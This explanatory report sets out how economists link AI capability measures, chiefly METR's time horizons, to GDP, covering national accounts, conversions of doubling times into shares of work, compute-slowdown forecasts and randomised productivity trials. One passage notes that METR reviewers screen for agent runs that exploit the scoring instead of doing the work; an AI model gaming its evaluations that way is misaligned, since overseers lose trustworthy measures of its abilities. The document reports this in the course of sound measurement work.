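# From AI capability trends to GDP: how economic models link the two

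## What capability trends and GDP each measure

Economic models of artificial intelligence link measures of what AI systems can do to gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of how much a country produces. To measure capability, researchers give successive systems the same tasks, record which tasks each one completes, and plot the results against release dates. On the best known of these plots, the measure has grown more than threefold a year since 2019, and faster recently. GDP in rich countries grows by a few per cent a year after inflation. In the United States, output per person has grown by close to 2% a year for about 150 years, a period that includes the spread of electricity, cars and computers.

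These rates do not contradict each other, because the two measures have different units. GDP is the total money value of what a country produces for final buyers. A capability measure shows how hard a task an AI system can complete, whether or not anyone would pay for the result. Linking the two requires a model, and these models use terms from the national accounts, which are government statisticians' records of a country's output.

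### Output in the national accounts

GDP is the market value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a given period. A good is final if its buyer does not use it up in making something else for sale. Goods and services that a firm uses up in this way are intermediate, and statisticians subtract their value from the firm's sales to avoid counting the same output twice. The remainder is the firm's value added, and GDP is the sum of the value added by all producers.

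Suppose a tax adviser bills households $100 and pays an AI company $10 to use a model, and the AI company pays $6 for electricity and rented servers. The $10 and the $6 are intermediate purchases. Value added is $90 at the adviser's firm, $4 at the AI company and $6 at the electricity and server suppliers, assuming they buy no inputs from other firms. The total contribution to GDP is $100, which is what the households paid. If the model now does half the adviser's work and the bill stays at $100, GDP does not change. GDP rises if the adviser uses the freed hours to serve a second client.

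Nominal output is production valued at current prices, and real output is the same production adjusted for price changes. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing nominal output by a deflator, a price index for the goods in question. If nominal output rises by 6% while the deflator goes from 100 to 104, real output has grown by 1.06/1.04 − 1, or about 1.9%. Measured real growth depends heavily on the deflator when prices change quickly, as the price of a given AI capability does.

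Economists then break real growth down by source. They weight the growth of capital and of labour by each one's share of national income, subtract both from real GDP growth, and call the remainder growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Suppose an economy grows by 2.5%, with capital up 3% at a weight of 0.4 and labour up 0.5% at a weight of 0.6. Capital accounts for 1.2 percentage points and labour for 0.3, which leaves 1 point of TFP growth. The tax adviser's second client would count towards TFP growth, since neither hours nor equipment went up.

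The accounts also divide growth by sector:

growth contribution = share of nominal GDP × real growth rate

A sector's contribution to GDP growth is its share of GDP multiplied by its real growth rate. A sector that makes up 2% of GDP and grows by 30% in real terms therefore contributes 0.6 percentage points. Even a sector growing very fast contributes little if its share is tiny. The growth rate assumed for AI also matters, since a sector with 1% of GDP whose real output rose to 6.9 times its previous level in a year (590% growth) would by itself add 5.9 points. A capability trend is not a valid value for that growth rate, because it does not measure output.

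### How METR measures a time horizon

The AI capability measure that economists use most is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the measure because scores on ordinary benchmarks have no clear meaning outside the benchmark.

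As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts (an average on a logarithmic scale, so one very slow attempt counts for less). Where no reliable timing exists, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. Each AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

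METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. With H for the horizon and t for the human time, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂H − log₂t)))

where b sets how steeply success falls off. At t = H the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so H is the 50% point. To take invented values, let H be two hours and b be 0.6. The agent then succeeds on 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks, and its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. An employer who needs reliable work will care more about the 24 minutes than the two hours.

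A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. The agent is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success varies from task to task, so it does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, who needs longer than a colleague who already knows the code.

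For an economist, the most important limit of the time horizon is that it doesn't measure how much work AI does. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas GDP would include a thousand sales. Cheaper computing could therefore multiply the work AI does without changing the horizon. A doubling of the horizon also need not change the amount of work.

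### From a doubling time to a growth rate

METR plots the horizons of successive leading models on a logarithmic scale, where growth at a constant rate is a straight line, and calculates the doubling time from the slope. A quantity that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year. Converting this factor to log points (100 times its natural logarithm) makes it easier to compare with GDP growth, because log points add up across years and nearly equal percentages for small changes.

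METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), a revision that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, gives a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table converts these published doubling times, and a more recent one of 3.6 months, into growth factors and log points. Its first rows show output growth of 2% a year and of 30% a year, the usual threshold for what economists call explosive growth.

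| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth factor per year | Log points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growing 2% a year | 35 years | 1.02 | 2 |
| Output growing 30% a year | 2.6 years | 1.3 | 26 |
| Time horizon, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 | 129 |
| Time horizon, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 | 193 |
| Time horizon, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 | 284 |
| Time horizon, November 2026 figure | 3.6 months | 10 | 231 |

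Small differences in the doubling time make large differences in the annual growth factor. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to annual growth factors of 10.6 to 4.8. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR had estimated 165 days for the same period using its older task suite, and it attributes the change mainly to the new mix of tasks.

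METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the analysis with human completion times treated as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR's stronger contractors took the harder tasks.

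The log points in the table also treat every tenfold rise in the horizon as the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises roughly with the logarithm of that time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in horizons came easily, which is a reason for caution in inferring an economic acceleration, or the lack of one, from the slope.

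### Whether the tasks are still hard enough

By early 2026 the leading models had nearly saturated the January suite, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. When a model completes almost every task, there are too few failures to determine precisely the task length at which its success rate falls to one half, so the estimate of its time horizon becomes very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

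The models of late 2026 are past that point, and METR has changed the tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports a new round of evaluations. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives the main results as a horizon of about one working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. This is the newest published trend, and its doubling time is within the range of METR's earlier estimates.

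METR can still place current models on the scale when the tasks have answers a computer can check. Work that calls for judgment, which is a large part of paid work, is harder to place. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The newest models did reach "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. Nobody can yet fit a doubling time to this improvement, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

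### Two other measures of AI progress

Single benchmarks also saturate, often within a year or two. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, which allows comparisons between models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. The index has wider coverage than METR's suite but lacks a natural unit like METR's hours, where a two-hour horizon is twice a one-hour horizon. A higher index score means that a model is better, but the economic value of the extra points has to be estimated separately.

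A high score does not guarantee work that an employer would accept. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two at the top of the index (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra). None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from the index with those that OpenAI and Google report for research work inside their own companies. Some gap was to be expected, because the test tasks are clean and the real ones are messy, but the gap was large. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure (about five doublings) and 41 times Google's.

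Effective compute, the other measure, describes what goes into a model. Compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses for training, and effective compute multiplies it by algorithmic efficiency, the gain from better methods. A developer with four times the compute, and methods that need half as much for the same result, has eight times the effective compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, an average of about 2.5-fold a year. Some growth models use the term differently. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) applies it to the compute that runs finished models, measured by the number of human researchers whose work it could do.

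### The links between capability and GDP

A forecast of GDP from any of these trends has to account for several steps. Capability determines the share of work that AI can do, but a week-long horizon in software does not show what that share is in nursing or sales. Firms then have to use AI for that work, which takes money and reorganisation. That use has to raise output, which depends on whether the people and machines doing the remaining tasks can keep up. Finally, the extra output has to enter measured GDP, which requires statisticians to record the sales and use deflators to separate price from quantity.

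Economists describe each step by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along a chain to get its overall strength. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% longer horizon raises the share of work AI can do by 0.1%, that a 1% larger share raises use by 0.5%, that 1% more use raises output by 0.1%, and that statisticians record all of the added output. The overall elasticity is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005. A horizon that grows by 193 log points a year would add about one percentage point to annual GDP growth, so capability can rise 6.9-fold a year while the economy grows a little faster than before.

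Any of these elasticities can change. When the time horizon doubled from one minute to two, AI became able to do little additional paid work, but a later doubling may add much more. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that most economically valuable tasks require. If progress is mainly narrow, the first elasticity in the chain can remain close to zero while the time horizon keeps doubling.

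## Turning a capability doubling time into a share of work

The first link between capability and GDP is the share of work that AI can do. Nobody has a complete list of the tasks in an economy, or even in one field, so researchers cannot just count the ones AI can handle. Anthropic has tried such a count for its own research. Tadepalli describes how the company sorted its model development into 378 task categories, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it, but published only aggregate shares. Researchers can instead infer the share from two things they can measure, the time horizon and how long people's tasks take.

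### Deriving the conversion

We can rank the tasks in a field by how long each takes a skilled human, and assume that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. The human-only share is then the fraction of working hours that people spend on tasks longer than the horizon. Hours are the right weight because an eight-hour task takes as much of a worker's time as eight one-hour tasks.

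The next assumption concerns how quickly the hours thin out as tasks get longer. The usual choice is a power law. With H for the horizon and S for the human-only share,

S(H) = S₀ × (H/h₀)^(−k)

where S₀ is the share of hours in tasks longer than some starting length h₀, and the exponent k sets how fast the share falls. Suppose k is 1 and half of a field's hours go into tasks longer than one hour. A quarter then go into tasks longer than two hours, and an eighth into tasks longer than four. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the human-only share by 2^(−k), however long the horizon already is. The exponent is therefore an elasticity: a 1% longer horizon lowers the human-only share by about k%.

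Time enters through the doubling time d. After a time t the horizon is H(0) × 2^(t/d), and substituting this into the power law gives

S(t) = S(0) × 2^(−kt/d)

If the horizon doubles every d days, the human-only share halves every d/k days. METR estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the share halves every 131 days when k is 1 and every 262 days when k is 0.5.

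### Two values for the exponent

In 2025, the computer scientist Boaz Barak worked through an example with k = 1 and a horizon that doubles every six months, which is slower than METR's recent estimates. If people must still do half the work in a field, their share halves with each doubling and falls to 1/32 after two years, or four doublings. AI could then do 31/32 of the work, or about 97%. Barak chose the exponent for simplicity and called the assumption very rough.

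Tadepalli estimated k to study the automation of AI research. The sample was 96 tasks from METR's January 2026 suite that at least one person had completed successfully with a recorded time. Tadepalli fitted only the 15 tasks longer than four hours, because a power law is meant to describe the long end of the distribution. For each task, Tadepalli divided its length by four hours and took the logarithm, then averaged these logarithms, weighted by hours, and took the reciprocal. The result is k = 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon removes about 60% of the remaining work.

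The estimate depends heavily on the four-hour cut-off. A two-hour cut-off gives a k of 0.73, and a one-hour cut-off gives 0.52, the bottom of Tadepalli's range. The top of the range, 1.87, comes from a METR study in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 issues from their own projects. METR had asked them for issues that would take at most two hours and told them to split longer ones. This made long tasks scarce in the sample, so the hours of work decline faster with task length than they do in ordinary work.

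The table shows the consequences for a horizon that doubles every 131 days. In the last column, the field's human-only share starts at 50%.

| Exponent k | Basis | Remaining work removed per doubling | Halving time of human-only share | Human-only share after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | METR tasks over one hour | 30% | 252 days | 18% |
| 0.73 | METR tasks over two hours | 40% | 179 days | 12% |
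| 1 | Barak's assumption | 50% | 131 days | 7% |
| 1.31 | METR tasks over four hours | 60% | 100 days | 4% |
| 1.87 | Developers' issues over four hours | 73% | 70 days | 1% |

Even the lowest exponent in the table implies that AI becomes able to do most of the remaining work within a year. That conclusion depends on the power law holding for tasks much longer than any in the data.

### Counting tasks and counting hours

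Barak and Tadepalli both use the letter k, but they measure different things. Barak assumed that the number of tasks longer than a given length falls in proportion to that length, while Tadepalli's exponent applies to hours. A long task takes more hours than a short one, so as length increases, hours fall more slowly than the number of tasks. In an exact power law, the exponent for hours is lower by one.

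A field might have 1,000 tasks of about an hour, 500 of about two hours, 250 of about four hours, and so on. The number of tasks falls with length as Barak assumed, but every group contains 1,000 hours of work, so the exponent for hours is zero. Each doubling of the horizon then moves a fixed number of percentage points of work from people to AI, whereas a power law in hours would move a fixed fraction of the work people still do. If tasks range from one minute to a working year of 2,000 hours, they span about 17 doublings, and each doubling moves about 6 points. With Barak's six-month doubling time, going from half to 97% takes about four years, twice as long as in his calculation.

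The METR data fit this slower pattern about as well as they fit a power law with k = 1.31. Tadepalli notes that the data are cut off at 18.5 hours, the length of the longest task in the sample. Suppose that the tasks in each doubling of length between 4 and 18.5 hours account for the same total hours. The average logarithm is then half of ln(18.5/4), or 0.77, and its reciprocal is 1.31, the published estimate. The same distribution would give an exponent of 1.73 for the number of tasks, and Tadepalli reports 1.74. Fifteen tasks are too few to rule out a real power law, but the sample's upper limit would produce an exponent of 1.31 even without one. Real research includes many tasks longer than 18.5 hours, so the true value is probably lower.

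Current models' horizon is also beyond the range of the fit, at about one working week, twice the length of the longest task in the sample. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 suite adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. If METR also timed people on these tasks, the results would show how work hours decline with task length near the current horizon.

### Whether software tasks represent the economy

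METR's tasks are mostly software work, and half of the timed tasks in Tadepalli's sample take people less than 25 minutes. GDPval, a collection of 1,320 tasks from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Its median task takes four hours, according to the professionals who wrote the tasks, and its longest takes 605 hours.

Tadepalli calculates an exponent of 1.34 for GDPval from the published quantiles and warns that it is based on tasks, not hours. Subtracting one gives about 0.34 for hours. At that value, each doubling of the horizon removes 21% of the remaining work, and the human-only share halves about every 385 days if the horizon doubles every 131 days. The estimate is fragile because it depends on two points of the distribution, one of which is the single 605-hour task. But it is the only one of these estimates that covers a broad range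 of occupations, and it implies a much slower decline in the human-only share than the METR tasks do.

The horizon itself also varies between fields. METR found similar exponential trends outside software but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A difference in level has a simple effect on the conversion. If the horizon in some field is a fixed fraction of the software horizon, the human-only share in that field follows the same path with a delay:

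delay = doubling time × log₂(software horizon / horizon in the field)

If a field's horizon is ten times shorter, the delay is 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at 131 days each. If it is a thousand times shorter, the delay is about three and a half years. A slope error, in which the field's horizon grows more slowly, is more serious because the delay keeps growing. For example, a field whose horizon doubles every 262 days takes twice as long to make the same gain.

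Barak pointed out that the need to manufacture robots at scale could also hold back the automation of physical work, even if the models controlling them kept improving. Suppose, as he roughly did, that half of all labour is cognitive and that AI can do none of the rest. When the human-only share of cognitive work falls from 50% to 3%, the human-only share of all work falls only from 75% to 52%. However fast the software horizon doubles, that share cannot fall below 50% until machines can do physical tasks.

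### Reliability and messy work

Many employers need a success rate well above 50%. Requiring more reliability appears to shorten the time horizon without changing how fast it grows. METR's original paper found the same doubling time for 50% and 80% horizons. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 26 minutes at 80%, a gap of 2.4 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, requiring 80% reliability means AI reaches a given share of work about ten months later.

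Requiring higher reliability shortens a model's time horizon. Extending the logistic curve through GPT-5's two horizons gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, which is eight doublings, or nearly three years, behind the 50% horizon. Nobody has measured the 99% horizon. METR explains that doing so would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result, though it expects the trend to be similar. Cotra also notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

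The gap between reliability levels stays constant only if the success curve keeps its shape as AI systems improve. Fithian's reanalysis supports the assumption that it does. On 11 of 12 measures, a version of the statistical model with one slope for all AI systems predicted held-out results better than METR's version, which fits a separate slope to each system.

Messiness is harder to classify. METR scores its tasks on 16 features that make real work messy. Tadepalli reports that the average score is 3.2, and no task scores above 8. Agents did worse on messier tasks. METR also found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Barak was sure that messiness lowers the level of the horizon but doubted that it affects the slope. He treated it as dividing every horizon by the same number.

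Newer evidence suggests a slope error. Naam compares OpenAI's internal figures with extrapolations of METR's trend and finds that the horizon for real research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, but a slope error has a plausible cause. Much of the progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. Newsroom America notes that this method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. If training improves checkable work faster than other work, the gap will keep widening.

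Some slope errors come from the measurement itself. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% reduction is only a third of a doubling, but because the newest models' horizons fell most, the correction flattens the trend line as well as lowering it.

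### A sloping success curve

The derivation assumed a sharp threshold, but measured success falls off gradually with task length, so AI fails at some short tasks and completes some long ones. Whether these errors cancel, or at most shift the level, depends on how k compares with the steepness of the curve.

On a logistic curve, the failure rate for a task of length t much shorter than the horizon H is approximately (t/H)^m, where m measures the curve's steepness. GPT-5's two horizons imply m = 0.83, so each doubling of the horizon cuts failures on short tasks by about 44%. If k is 1.31, each doubling also cuts the hours in tasks above the horizon by 60%. Because the failures on short tasks shrink more slowly, they come to make up most of what AI cannot do, and the total also ends up falling by 44% per doubling. In general, the smaller of k and m sets the rate at which the human-only share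 falls. If k is 0.5 or below, as the broader data suggest, k sets the rate, and the curve's slope affects only the level of the human-only share.

Tadepalli justifies a threshold by citing a model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. That model has m = 1, so it too limits the decline to about half per doubling. Barak read METR's curves more optimistically, as showing that models almost always succeed on tasks below a certain length. If he is right, the logistic curve overstates failures on short tasks, and the sharp threshold is a better approximation than this calculation implies.

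### The pace of past automation

Barak compared his result with charts by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti covering about 80 years. Over that period the share of tasks done by machines rose slowly and roughly in a straight line, at single-digit percentage rates that often declined. A human-only share that halves every few months, or even every year, would be a sharp break with this record.

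He therefore also considered a much slower case, which he thought was perhaps more reasonable, in which AI takes over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. AI's share of tasks then takes 29 years, instead of two, to rise from half to 97%. If the horizon quadruples every year, as Barak assumed, the slower case corresponds to an exponent of about 0.07, far below any estimate from task lengths.

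A straight line is consistent with exponential growth in capability, because an exponential horizon produces one when every doubling of task length contains the same number of hours. But the conversion gives a faster rate than the historical record. In the example with tasks from a minute to a year, a 131-day doubling time adds more than 16 percentage points of work a year. Part of the difference comes from adoption. The historical record covers work that machines took over in practice, while the conversion estimates what AI could do if everyone used it, and past technologies could do many things for years before most firms adopted them.

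### What happens if compute grows more slowly

All of these calculations extrapolate the doubling time, and the horizon has grown alongside a rapid increase in computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the connection in two steps. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and therefore on both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency in turn improves through experiments, and these also need compute. Slower growth in compute therefore holds back the horizon twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. In symbols,

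growth of horizon = ε × (1 + r) × growth of compute

where ε is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute and r is the elasticity of algorithmic efficiency with respect to experimental compute. Because both horizons and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that ε is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the horizon. With the paper's estimates for ε (0.45) and r (0.95), a 1% increase in compute raises the horizon by about 0.9%.

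Whitfill and colleagues checked whether the elasticity is constant in two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after adjusting for how efficiently the developers had used the compute. The horizons levelled off slightly at the top of the range. Most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the researchers do not treat the result as decisive.

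The paper's forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, which imply slower growth from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. They also grow if returns to compute diminish. In a version of the model that assumes this, the delay to a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, as halving the growth of compute alone would still reduce the growth of the horizon by about 45%.

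Progress since then has been faster than even the forecast that assumed no slowdown. The paper's baseline was a doubling time of seven months, and the current one is about half that. Going from a horizon of one working week to one working month takes about two doublings. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, that is a little over seven months, which puts the one-month horizon in mid-2027.

Whether the faster pace lasts depends on its cause. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. Spending on it could then no longer grow much faster than the total compute budget. The November doubling time of 3.6 months is longer than the 89 days METR had measured for the period since 2024. This is compatible with a mild slowdown, although METR changed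 its tasks between the two measurements.

The other explanation is that AI now does part of the research. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this by assumption, since compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress in their main model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal evidence. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

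If compute growth slows, the human-only share of work falls more slowly too. That share halves every d/k, so if compute growth halves and the horizon's doubling time d rises from 131 to 262 days, the halving time also doubles, whatever the value of k. The models differ on what happens if compute stops growing. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the horizon eventually stops growing too. Tadepalli attributes 46% of past horizon growth to better software (range 31% to 71%). If that part continued without more compute, the horizon would still double about every 285 days. This would require researchers, human or artificial, to keep finding better algorithms without ever larger experiments. GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation, links effective compute directly to the share of tasks that AI can do, without using the time horizon.

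## What better models have done for productivity

Converting time horizons to a share of work estimates what AI could take over. The next link is how much more people and firms produce as models improve, measured by the elasticity of output with respect to capability. Cunningham and colleagues collected published estimates for the main elasticities in their model and found little direct evidence on this one. The figures they cite come from a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues (2026). Nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

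### Why nobody has a good estimate

An elasticity requires a percentage change in capability, and most capability scales do not allow one. The zero point of the Epoch Capabilities Index is arbitrary, so a rise from 150 to 153 is not a 2% improvement in any economic sense. Cunningham and colleagues get around this by defining capability as e raised to the power of the index, which makes each extra point a 2.7-fold increase. Another base would be equally valid but would give a different elasticity. Researchers can avoid the choice by relating output to something they can count, such as a model's training compute or release date.

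Benchmark saturation is a second obstacle. Effects on a firm's output take years to appear, and by then the leading models often score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to measure further progress. The usable capability data therefore ends before there is enough output data to compare with it.

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most tasks at work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why high scores may bring little economic change. Test designers often calibrate benchmarks to distinguish new models from old ones, without using a human standard, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train their models to do well on the tests.

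Usage data show how often people use AI but rarely what they produce with it, so they do not fill the gap. Cunningham and colleagues would like records of AI use on individual tasks to be linked to the output of the same firm or sector. Even linked records would be subject to selection bias, since firms that adopt AI early might have grown faster anyway. A randomised trial removes that bias by randomly assigning participants to different models.

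### Trials that vary the model

Most trials of AI at work compare people who have a model with people who have none. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) also compared different models. Merali randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 language models or to a control group. After translating a first text without help, they translated five short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Three experienced translators graded every text on a seven-point scale, and a grade of six or more earned a bonus.

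Access to any of the models cut the average time per text from ten minutes to just under seven. Among the models, each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 12.3% less time per text, grades 0.25 points higher and 16.1% higher earnings per minute, including bonuses. A tenfold increase in compute is 230 log points and the time saving is about 13 log points, so the elasticity of speed with respect to compute is roughly 0.06.

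How much a better model raises output depends on who uses it. Translators who had been slower than the median on the first text saved 21.1% of their time for each tenfold increase in compute, while the faster half saved 4.9%.

A second trial used tasks closer to office work. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (the two papers share a main title), assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or to no AI. Each did a task from their own profession, such as evaluating vendor contracts or analysing an A/B test. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if it was graded at least five out of seven.

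Access to any AI model raised base earnings per minute by 81%, which measures speed because the base payment per task was fixed. Grades rose by 0.6 points, and total earnings per minute, including bonuses, rose by 146%. Differences between models were much smaller, with each later year of release associated with 8% less time per task (p ≈ 0.04). At that rate, going from no AI to any model increased speed by as much as about seven years of model progress would.

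Even the 8% may overstate how much newer models improve on older ones. Merali's analysis counts the control group, which had no model, as month zero, the month of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Part of the slope may therefore come from having a model at all rather than from having a newer one.

Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to larger training runs and 44% to better algorithms. This split is unreliable because it depends on an estimate that using ten times as much compute saves 6% of task time. That estimate has a p-value of 0.31, so an apparent effect of that size could easily arise by chance if compute had no effect. The algorithmic share is what remains after subtracting the compute share, so it also includes gains from users learning to work with AI.

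The gain also depended on the type of task. AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but by a statistically insignificant $0.34 on tasks that required several steps with other software, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants had only a text chat window with little tool access, so this second result is a poor guide to the effects of 2026 agents, which operate such software themselves.

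### When people lower the quality of the work

Merali also had the models do the analysis and writing tasks alone. The models' grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than six out of seven. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whichever model they had.

Participants improved on drafts from the weaker models, whose own answers scored 3.3 to 3.7, but made drafts from the strongest worse. These edits also cost them money, since many of the unedited answers would have earned the $15 bonus. Merali concludes that people can improve only on work slightly better than their own. Some of the drop in quality may instead come from how participants prompted the models.

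In the translation trial, by contrast, grades for AI-assisted work rose with compute. The ceiling therefore depends on the type of work, and perhaps on how well people can recognise a better answer. Where there is a ceiling, a firm gets the benefit of a better model's quality only if it changes who makes the final decision about the result.

The 8% yearly fall in task time is about 8 log points, while METR's time horizon has grown by 193 log points a year since 2023. The elasticity of speed with respect to the horizon is therefore about 0.04, so a doubling of the horizon makes an assisted worker about 3% faster. This estimate applies to people working with AI on short tasks, and does not cover tasks that AI starts to complete alone, where the saving in human time can jump from a few per cent to nearly 100%.

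### METR's trials with software developers

AI has advanced most visibly in programming, and the best-known negative result also comes from that field. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI saved time on the 246 tasks from 16 METR participants that Tadepalli later used. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

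Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The sample was small and the developers knew their code unusually well, so the slowdown may not extend to other programmers. But the developers' estimate afterwards was off by almost 40 percentage points, which is a reason for caution about other figures on AI and productivity, since most come from asking people.

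METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider its results unreliable. In the raw estimates, which METR (2026) published in February, ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include zero.

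The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, which METR also attributes to a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. For example, if AI saved 5% of the time on eight tasks and 60% on two others of the same length, the average saving would be 16%, but the trial would measure 5% if developers withheld those two. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task took.

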